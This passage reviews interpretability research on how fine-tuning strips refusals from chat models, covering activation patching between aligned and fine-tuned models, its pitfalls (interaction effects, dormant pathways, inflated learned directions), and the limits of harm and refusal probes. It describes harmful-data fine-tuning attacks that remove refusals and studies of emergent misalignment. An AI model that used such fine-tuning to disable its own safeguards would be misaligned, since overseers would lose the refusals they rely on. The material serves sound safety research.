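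The complete-cut result also provides a check on other studies. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied states from a chat version of Llama-3.2-1B into its pre-trained version, one layer at a time, and measured the preference for good answers over bad ones in 80 pairs. The effect peaked at a middle layer, and copying late layers had little effect. But copying the whole state after the last layer should have transferred almost the entire difference between the two models. Either that difference was small and the middle-layer patch had a larger effect, or the late patches did not copy the whole state. Without knowing which, it would be risky to conclude that alignment sits in the middle layers.

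### Patches that could tell the accounts apart

Judging from the table, a better test is to compare the effect across layers. If copying the aligned state after layer 31 restores little of the safe behavior and copying it after layer 32 restores nearly all of it, that is a reason to suspect layer 32. Guo and colleagues report that the effect grew with depth and became dominant at the last layer, so this part of their evidence gives the output-stage account some support.

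However, they copied the state only at the position that produces the first word of the answer. Later layers can still read from the other positions, which keep their fine-tuned states. An early patch at one position may therefore restore little even if all the damage is in the early layers. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that in an older chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, information about harmful words reached the final position only at around layer 14. Before that layer, a patch at the final position transfers little of this information. An effect that grows with depth is thus partly a result of the method.

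A sharper test would hold the last layer's input fixed. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the complete states that enter the last layer in the aligned and fine-tuned models, at every position. Let $Y(a,x)$ be the margin when the last layer and the final two steps have weights $a$ and receive $x$. The lost margin then splits into two parts:

$$Y(0,x_0) - Y(1,x_1) = \underbrace{Y(0,x_0) - Y(1,x_0)}_{\text{changed last layer}} + \underbrace{Y(1,x_0) - Y(1,x_1)}_{\text{changed input}}$$

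Suppose again that the aligned model has a margin of +4 and the fine-tuned model −2. If the fine-tuned last layer produces −1 from the aligned input, its own changes account for five of the six lost points, as the output-stage account requires. If it produces +3, they account for only one point, and the rest of the damage came from earlier layers. A patch after the last layer would restore close to 100% in both cases. (Starting from the altered input instead can give a different split, because the two changes may interact.)

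Researchers can also copy the output of one component, such as the last layer's MLP, and leave the rest of the residual stream alone. This patch could fail, so a success would be stronger evidence. It would show that the MLP's output carries the loss of safety, but that output may have changed only because the MLP received a different input. The fixed-input test separates the effect of that different input from the effect of changes to the MLP's own weights.

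Lee and colleagues tested, layer by layer, models that had lost their refusals in a different way. They fine-tuned six chat models with LoRA on up to 100 harmful examples. They then copied the aligned model's whole state at one layer into the fine-tuned model, at every position in the prompt and again for each new word of the answer. They measured the share of harmful requests that the model refused coherently, judging its full answer rather than the first word alone. They used the patch after the last layer only as a ceiling for comparing the other layers.

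Refusals returned abruptly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused almost nothing after the attack, and copying the safe model's state into it after the thirteenth of 32 layers brought back at most 5% of refusals. When the state was copied after the sixteenth layer, the model refused 77–91% of the requests, compared with 92–96% before the attack. The upper 16 layers still had their fine-tuned weights but produced refusals when they received an aligned state, so a broken output stage cannot be the main explanation for this model. The team acknowledges that changes in the upper layers may still have contributed in combination with the altered input.

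This doesn't refute Guo and colleagues. They fine-tuned on harmless data and changed every weight, whereas the standard attack in the other study trained only the attention matrices, so the MLP matrix whose sharpness rose 11.2-fold could not have changed there. An obvious next step is to run the same layer-by-layer test on Guo and colleagues' models. If their account is right, refusals should stay missing until very late.

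Patching earlier layers has also helped researchers study emergent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a model that gave misaligned responses in about 32% of evaluations, even though its training penalised certain internal features at one layer. To test whether the layers up to that point still contributed, the team replaced their activations with the original model's. The later layers then seemed less able to produce misaligned answers, which the team considers weak but consistent evidence that the earlier layers prepare the misbehaviour.

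Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested much smaller parts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each model they selected five attention heads and replaced their contributions with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers:

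| Fine-tuning data | No patch | Five selected heads | Random heads, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This result is not mathematically guaranteed. Five heads are a small part of a network with 576, and in every model the selected set beat all ten random sets. The answers did not become less coherent, so the patch did not simply break the models. The evidence is still limited, because each percentage comes from 144 answers to nine prompts. The replacement contributions also came from heads that had received the original model's states, so the problem may be in the heads' inputs rather than in the heads themselves.

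### Different fine-tuning, different damage

Three of the five selected heads were the same in all three of Haseeb and Tahir's models, which suggests that some internal changes recur across datasets. Research on refusals gives less reason to expect changes to recur.

Leong and colleagues used two methods from Qi and colleagues to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat, training one model on ten harmful examples and another on ten examples of absolute obedience. Both models were about equally harmful, with average scores near 4.5 out of 5. The team divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful request, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal without giving harmful content.

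Training on harmful examples disturbed the first stage. A probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the middle layers, but it was much less accurate after layer 19. In the obedience model, the probe worked about as well as in the aligned model. Both kinds of training made the model less likely to start with a refusal, but training on harmful examples lowered the scores of refusal words nearly twice as much (by 7.0 on average, compared with 3.9).

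The last layer's MLP contributed most to the changes in first-word scores in both models, mainly by favouring compliance. This result anticipates Guo and colleagues' account but has the same gap, since the MLP's contribution may have changed because its input did. Leong and colleagues patched activations only between prompts, such as a request about making a bomb and one about making a pie. They compared models using probes and the logit lens instead, so they could not settle the question either.

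The third stage differed too. Even when the team supplied the first 50 tokens of a refusal, the models still produced unsafe answers about half as often as without a prefix, and the obedience model was generally worse than the other. Guo and colleagues removed nearly all harmful compliance with only a short apology in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples. Either the two kinds of fine-tuning damage different parts of the process, or the extra safety training made the later part more robust.

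The layer at which copying the aligned state restores refusals can vary even within one model. Lee and colleagues repeated their attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the lowest 18 layers frozen, so that training could change only the layers above. The model again stopped refusing, but copying restored refusals only at the 28th or 29th layer, compared with the 16th before. When they froze no layers and trained on five harmful examples instead of 100, copying restored refusals at the 13th.

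## How can activation patching misstate the size or place of an effect?

Copying an activation from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one shows exactly what those two models do under that one change. Researchers can still misjudge how much of the damage a component accounts for, or which few directions account for it. The copied part may matter only because other parts have changed too. It may act through a pathway that is normally inactive, or much of its effect may come from how researchers chose it. Nearly all the evidence on these problems comes from comparing two prompts in one model, so applying it to fine-tuning requires some inference.

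### One component, two scores

Patching in opposite directions gives the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE), which differ by the interaction (INT). Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this difference to the transformer architecture. An attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers receive that output mixed with the *bypass*, which is the stream that entered the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. A patch changes the head's output but not the bypass.

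The stream that enters the layer feeds both the head and the bypass, so it is a recanting witness, like the size of the weight update in the earlier example of drift. Researchers can measure all the mixed outcomes here, but the total effect still doesn't divide into one share for the head and one for the bypass. Later layers receive the sum of the two, and the effect of changing both together may differ from the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

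How far it can differ depends on three things. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the two runs, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi(z)$ the outcome as a function of the residual stream $z$. Then:

$$|\text{INT}| \;\le\; \|\delta_M\| \cdot \|\delta_B\| \cdot \max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

The interaction is at most the size of the head's change times the size of the bypass's change times the maximum curvature of the later layers' response anywhere between the four runs. It is zero if the head or the bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers respond linearly.

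Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every attention head in both patching directions on several tasks and compared the two rankings. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996, so the direction hardly mattered. It mattered much more in *indirect object identification*, where the model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt only swapped the names, but it fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the second prompt used new names and repeated none of them. On a task about which years can follow a given year, the correlation was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

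Four heads of GPT-2 small show how this happens. The scores are changes in the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, and the ranks are out of 144 heads:

| Head | Job | PIE | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
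| L8H6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |

Putting L9H9's normal output into the run with the altered prompt moves the model strongly towards the right name. Removing that output from the normal run changes little, because an interaction of −2.281 cancels most of the effect. For the last two heads, putting their normal output into the altered run has no effect, but the normal run depends on it. A researcher who used only one kind of patch would miss either the heads that copy the name or the heads that determine which name is copied.

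### Backups that single patches miss

The team that first mapped this circuit removed whole groups of heads, which researchers now seldom do, and found that some heads take over when the main name-copying heads are gone. In the data of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, removing the backup head L10H2 lowers the score gap by only 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 once the three main heads are missing. Another head, L11H2, lowers the score gap by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 when the main heads are missing. Someone who tested one head at a time would dismiss L10H2 and count L11H2 as harmful.

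A single head's interaction doesn't reliably identify backups either. The four backup heads that most closely resemble the main heads all have negative interactions, as one might expect of redundant parts, but three of them have almost the same effect whether or not the main heads are present.

The effects of removing separate groups of heads also don't add up to the effect of removing them all. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowers the score gap by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the gap while the circuit is working, but shift it towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed.

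The NIE and the PIE each miss a different group of heads, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't recommend replacing the NIE with the PIE. They would keep the interaction as a diagnostic, because a large one indicates that a component's effect depends on its surroundings. This seems right, and measuring the interaction for a single component takes only four runs. Checking every combination of components remains impractical.

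### If the later layers have changed too

The bound assumes that every run uses the same later layers, but fine-tuning can change them too. What follows is inferred from the formula and has not been tested on fine-tuned models.

Suppose that the later layers respond in a straight line in both models, with slopes $w_0$ in the aligned model and $w_1$ in the fine-tuned one. Patching the same change $\delta_M$ into each then gives:

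$$\text{PIE} = w_0 \cdot \delta_M, \qquad \text{NIE} = w_1 \cdot \delta_M, \qquad \text{INT} = (w_1 - w_0)\cdot \delta_M$$

There is now an interaction, even with no curvature and no change in the bypass. If the later layers had become three times as sensitive to the altered activation, we would see the PIE of −1 and NIE of −3 from the earlier invented example.

Giving both models the same prompt therefore doesn't keep the interaction small the way near-identical prompts did in the singular and plural task. A short LoRA run may change the activations and the later layers so little that both patches give about the same result. Full fine-tuning that removes most refusals probably changes them too much for that. If training freezes all the layers above the patched site, the original bound applies again.

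The backup heads suggest that an aligned model might have several components that can each trigger a refusal. If one were damaged, the others would still trigger it. Patching them one at a time in the aligned model would then give each a score near zero, even though fine-tuning had to disable them all.

### A pathway that the network leaves idle

Researchers often copy only a direction or a small subspace, because a feature may be spread across many neurons. If the recipient's activation is $h$, the donor's is $h'$ and $d$ is a direction of length one, the patched activation is:

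$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (d \cdot h' - d \cdot h)\, d$$

A popular method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS) keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the direction $d$ until copying along it produces the desired output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change the network's answer even when the network doesn't use that direction for the task. Such a direction combines a *disconnected* component, which differs between the two prompts but affects nothing later in the network, with a *dormant* component, which could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either component alone does nothing, but patching along their sum can change the answer.

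Their example is a network with three hidden neurons. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, so the network simply returns its input. Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5:

| Copied from the donor | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
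| Second neuron (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal between the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the fifth row, the states differ by 4 along the first neuron. The component of that difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0), so the patch sets the second neuron to 2, a value it never takes in normal use. The second neuron's output weight is 2, so this adds the missing 4 to the output. Patching along the diagonal therefore gives the same output as patching the third neuron, even though the third neuron alone determines the output in normal use.

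To look for the same thing in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for indirect object identification. The layer has 3,072 hidden values and a matrix that compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state have no influence on anything later. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, then removed the part of it that the matrix ignores. They also copied the whole hidden state. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream, where they counted as ignored whatever the three main name-copying heads don't read. An effect of 100% means that the model's average preference for the right name has fallen to zero:

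| Site | Learned direction | Without the ignored part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden state | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction fails two tests that the residual-stream direction passes. It loses most of its effect when a component that cannot affect the output on its own is removed, and copying the MLP's whole hidden state slightly strengthens the right answer instead of weakening it. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. This is hard to explain if the direction depends on something the layer has learned.

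They expect the problem to be common. It can arise in any MLP layer between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and a later component that reads it. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, and checking which components write to a learned direction and which read from it.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed DAS, and they argue that good explanations can fail the test. In the toy network, the third neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so even this direction has a part that doesn't affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

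The counterexample is less damaging than it looks. The same arithmetic moves the output to 2.6 for the diagonal, so the test would rank the idle route above the working one. But both figures depend on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we stretch it back to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 in both cases. Wu and colleagues write that this rescaling would make the third neuron look worse, but it lets the neuron pass. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions in the toy network, because the output there reads only one direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the matrix reads 768 directions.

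Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. Nothing prevents real inputs from producing activations along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may well have a part that those layers ignore. The 46.7% effect also corresponds to a changed answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that a single component seldom decides an answer, and that three components with this effect would together do so. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues fairly object that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

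Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure" in the network. Makelov and colleagues partly agree, conceding that a change of coordinates for the toy network's hidden state makes the diagonal the active direction and the other directions inactive. They also accept that an MLP layer might contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel, but they doubt that this happens in every layer that has a direction like the diagonal.

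A study of lost safety doesn't need to settle what to call this effect. An inactive route that could restore refusals is a real property of the fine-tuned model, and might help repair it. But if fine-tuning didn't change the part of the route that later layers use, the loss of safety didn't happen through that route.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the entire state that contains it (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's state, and let $w$ be the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with each coordinate of the state. For small changes, the effect of copying along a direction $d$, and the sum over a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, are:

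$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad \sum_j e(d_j) \approx w \cdot \Delta$$

The effects of the individual directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

Suppose the donor's state minus the recipient's is $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and a change in the state affects the output by its dot product with $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and copying the perpendicular component has an effect of −0.207. The effect of 1.207 exceeds that of the whole state because the copy raises the second coordinate by 0.354, even though donor and recipient have the same value there. Copying the perpendicular component lowers that coordinate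 by the same amount, so its negative effect isn't evidence of a second mechanism that opposes the first.

The largest effect that one direction can have on a single pair of prompts is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\|\Delta\|)$, and training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will move the direction towards this limit. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding greater confidence in the donor's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models at the final state before the output, where patching the whole state gives exactly the total effect. In tasks with two possible answers, the typical angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ was about 80 degrees, at which a direction can in theory produce up to 3.3 times the total effect. Directions trained with cross-entropy typically produced between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. Training from the same starting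 directions to match the total effect typically ended within 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the choice of objective.

An inflated effect can also make a feature appear to be in the wrong place. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a short film review and predicts whether the verdict is good or bad. At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole state produced about 0.10 of the total effect, while copying a learned direction produced 0.86. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later layers' attention patterns fixed, the learned direction's effect dropped to 0.09, because it had worked mainly by increasing later positions' attention to the verb. A map of learned effects would show the verb as a major carrier of sentiment at that layer, although the network passes on little sentiment information from there.

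Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these learned effects were small.

Testing on new prompts does not remove the excess, because the new prompts often share the shift that the direction exploits. Counting changed answers can hide it, since an answer that has already flipped cannot flip further. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend this check instead:

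1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and in combination with one other region of the same layer, and take the larger effect as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

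They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed, to see which route its effect takes.

The check measures the size of an effect and cannot confirm that a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, the diagonal has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has an excess, but Makelov and colleagues had good reasons to think the network uses it.

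Tanyel and Ayvaz studied only models without safety training, and always compared two prompts. The decomposition needs only two states and one set of later layers, so it should also hold when the donor is an aligned model and the recipient a fine-tuned one. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a difference of means has no such excess, to a first approximation, if all the pairs of inputs change the state along one line and each input's class fixes its answer. This result may not carry over to the refusal direction in cross-model patching, even though that direction is usually a difference of means. In cross-model patching, $\Delta$ is the difference between two models on the same prompt, and the refusal direction need not lie along it.

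### States that the network never produces

In the three-neuron example, the diagonal patch set a neuron to a value that no input could have produced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is a general risk. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. They examined three common methods in real models, including DAS and patches along a difference of means, and all three moved states away from their natural distribution.

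A patch that creates an unusual state is often harmless, for instance if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It becomes a problem when it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns four-number states to class A or class B. One of its units computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and passes on the result only if it is positive, which never happens with natural states. The difference between the two class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class-B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally inactive unit now has a value of 0.5, the other units stay at zero, and the network outputs class A.

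The patch changed the answer through a unit that no real member of class A activates, even though it seems to have found what separates the classes. If we move the patched state to the nearest point between the real class-A states, the answer no longer changes. Avoiding an inflated objective doesn't prevent this problem, because this direction wasn't trained.

A patched state can also behave normally in one context and strangely in another. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces class A when a separate context signal is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it produces a third class, though an unpatched state would not at those levels. A short list of test prompts could easily miss this.

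Grant and colleagues added a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search (DAS) to keep patched states close to natural states with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, replacing the usual objective with a version of this term cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions that produced less divergence also tended to work better on a new set of classes. They caution that a small distance reduces the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't rule one out, and advise reporting the divergence and testing patches in varied contexts.

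In cross-model patching, even a complete state from the aligned model may be unlike any state the fine-tuned model produces. It therefore makes sense to compare the patched state with the fine-tuned model's own states across many prompts.

### A claim that "this subspace carries the lost safety"

In an invented example, a team trains a small subspace in a middle layer so that copying the aligned model's values in that subspace into the fine-tuned model brings refusals back. The patch restores 90% of the lost refusal margin, and the team concludes that the subspace carries the lost safety. But the same 90% could arise in several ways, which other measurements would help distinguish.

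If most of the subspace's apparent effect depends on interaction with the other changes that fine-tuning made, the reverse patch will be weak. For example, putting the fine-tuned values into the aligned model might remove only 10% of the margin.

A dormant pathway could also lead a team to accept a wrong explanation. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, one for answer format and one for refusal, and that later layers use only the second. The aligned model is at (5, 3) and the fine-tuned model at (1, 3), so fine-tuning has changed only the format coordinate here, and the damage is in the later layers. Copying the aligned model's whole activation into the fine-tuned model restores no refusals. Copying only the component along the diagonal moves the fine-tuned model to (3, 5), which raises the refusal coordinate above its value in either model and may well bring refusals back. A team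 that saw this would wrongly report that fine-tuning had weakened the refusal signal at this site.

With an inflated subspace, the site accounts for some of the loss, but less than the team reports. For example, patching the subspace might restore 90%, while patching the whole state at the same site restores only 40%. A subspace trained to match the whole-state effect would also restore about 40%, and the team could defend that figure. The other 50 points would come from a training objective that rewarded a stronger push towards refusal.

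If the patch relies on states outside the normal range, its effect may vanish when the team replaces each patched state with the nearest one that the fine-tuned model produces without the patch. The patched model might also start refusing harmless requests that the team hadn't tested. Its later layers would still be able to produce refusals from unusual states, but the team would not know which change from fine-tuning had stopped them from doing so in normal use.

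## What can a probe or a measured shift in representations establish?

Many explanations of lost safety rely on measurements that don't change the model's computation. Researchers train a probe to detect harmful requests, or calculate how far a direction in the activations has rotated, and compare the aligned model with the fine-tuned one. These measurements take less compute than patching and can rule out some explanations. But they only show what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information.

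### How researchers train a probe

Most probes are logistic regressions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, recorded the residual stream at one layer for a set of safe and unsafe prompts and averaged it over each prompt's last eight tokens. Training then finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that make the following probability high for unsafe prompts and low for safe ones:

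$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. A prompt's score depends only on its activation's component along $w$, so moving the activation in any perpendicular direction leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with harmless prompts at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (4, 1), and later layers use only the second coordinate to decide whether to refuse. A probe will rely mostly on the first coordinate, where the gap is wider. If fine-tuning moves harmful prompts to (4, 0), the later layers can no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, but the probe still separates the two groups perfectly.

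A probe may also detect little more than alarming words. To test for this, Tsatsos used prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and compared the probes with a classifier given only the text. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On a second set of prompts, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't.

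### From readable to used

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising, so they subtracted its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. A team studying harmful requests could label topics at random and test the probe on new prompts about the same topics. High selectivity shows that the probe isn't just memorising, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found.

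In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses the properties that a probe can decode. They removed a property from the model's activations by repeatedly training linear classifiers to predict it and erasing the directions the classifiers found, then checked whether the model's predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property affected the model's predictions.

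Experiments that remove a signal are also hard to interpret. In *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby and colleagues tested removal methods and found a trade-off between completeness (how thoroughly a method changes the targeted property) and selectivity (how little it disturbs other properties). If a team erases a harm signal and refusals continue, some of the signal may have survived, and if refusals stop, the erasure may have damaged something else.

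Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared two directions that can be read from a model's internal states by intervening on both. The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, received 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. It refused some and answered others wrongly. A probe predicted which of the two would happen 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier based on the question alone. For 30 wrongly answered questions, Kazei then shifted the model's internal state just before the answer along the probe's direction, by about 0.9 times the state's usual length. The share of answers that opened with refusal phrases rose from 10% to 97%, although only 30% became full refusals. Shifts of the same size in random directions had little effect.

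Pushing along a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers gave no comparable control. The few answers that changed did so whichever way Kazei pushed. The probe for correctness had beaten the question-only classifiers by just 2.4 points, which is within the noise, so the direction may have carried little information for the model to use. That makes this result weak evidence that a model can represent something without using it. There is better evidence that a probe can separate two groups well without showing how much the model uses that direction. A refusal probe fitted to the state before the model's final rescaling step separated the groups equally well but had half the causal effect. The study involved no fine-tuning, and refusing an unanswerable question may work differently from refusing a harmful one.

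### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

If a model represents harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse, fine-tuning could remove refusals and leave the recognition of harm intact. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared these with two ordinary clusters, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones.

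At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, so the activations there reflected harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, the same requests lay closer to the accepted cluster.

To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the model's representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged. A reader commenting on their forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" isn't a refusal to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes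 signals for producing refusal words, which is a narrower role than its name suggests.

The steering result also did not hold up in one model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) initially found that adding the harm direction changed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers. In a rerun that matched the size of the push and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction changed no answers. The result for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where 33% of answers changed, still stands.

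*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested the separation in 15 models. A harm score can predict refusals simply because most models refuse obviously harmful requests, so the study compared refused with answered requests only when the other models had refused them equally often. With that control, the score at the end of the instruction predicted a model's own refusals of harmful requests with an AUC of 0.59, against 0.76 for the same method at the end of the prompt. This supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two positions.

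Detecting harmful requests from a model's representations doesn't show that the model understands harm in any rich sense. When Mishra and colleagues reworded harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look alarming, Zhao and colleagues' original detector had a median AUC of 0.62 and did worse than a word-count classifier (0.75) in every model. Linear probes trained on 2,000 examples per class reached 0.81, about the same as a text classifier trained on the same examples. The probes were clearly better only at recognising harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. Much of what people call a model's "knowledge" of harm may therefore be information about topic and wording, which we would have little reason to expect fine-tuning to destroy.

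Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. According to the abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, this had "minimal impact" on the internal harmfulness signal. Their project page makes the same claim about the refusal signal. If the claim about refusal is right, a measurement that tracks refusal in the aligned model stops tracking it after fine-tuning, so researchers can't assume the measurement still means the same thing.

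### When the aligned model's probe fails

One way to check whether a harm signal has survived fine-tuning is to fit a probe on the aligned model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. If the probe fails, fine-tuning may have moved the signal, weakened it or removed it. Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model, and then applying the refitted probe to the aligned model, can help distinguish these cases. The table shows the expected results.

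| What happened to the harm signal | Aligned model's probe on fine-tuned model | Refitted probe on fine-tuned model | Refitted probe on aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores shifted equally | High AUC, wrong threshold | High AUC | High AUC, wrong threshold |
| It turned to a very different direction | Low AUC | High AUC | Low AUC |
| It weakened in place | Reduced AUC | Reduced AUC | High AUC |
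| One of two copies disappeared | Low AUC if the probe relied on that copy | High AUC | High AUC |
| It disappeared | AUC near 0.5 | AUC near 0.5 | AUC near 0.5 |

Testing transfer in both directions helps distinguish the cases in the second and fourth rows. A signal that has rotated and a signal that has lost one of its copies can give the same results until someone applies the fine-tuned model's probe to the aligned model.

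Fine-tuning often shifts all of a probe's scores equally. Lee and colleagues applied the aligned models' probes to the six chat models that had lost their refusals after training on 100 harmful examples. Across 72 measurements, the AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but in 49 of them the probe's original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. For example, if harmful prompts used to score +2 and harmless ones −2, and fine-tuning subtracts 3 from both, the harmful prompts still rank higher, but all fall below a threshold of zero. Setting a new threshold from harmless prompts alone often helped but not always, with accuracies between 45% and 97%.

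Leong and colleagues' earlier conclusion that harmful examples disturb the harm signal in the upper layers looks less certain because they relied on the aligned model's probe and did not report refitting it. The signal may have changed direction in those layers rather than faded.

Training a new probe can recover a signal even when the model was trained against the original probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a probe to train models with about a billion weights to avoid toxic text, and found that newly trained probes consistently regained high accuracy. In that case, the original probe's failure indicated that the signal had changed form.

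A probe's result can also depend on the position where it is measured. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares pre-trained models with their post-trained versions. Probes for a text's authorship transferred between the two versions with little loss at the positions of the text, but only partially at the position where the answer forms. Probes trained separately on each version could still recover authorship there, though in four of six model families they worked less well on the post-trained version for at least one set of texts.

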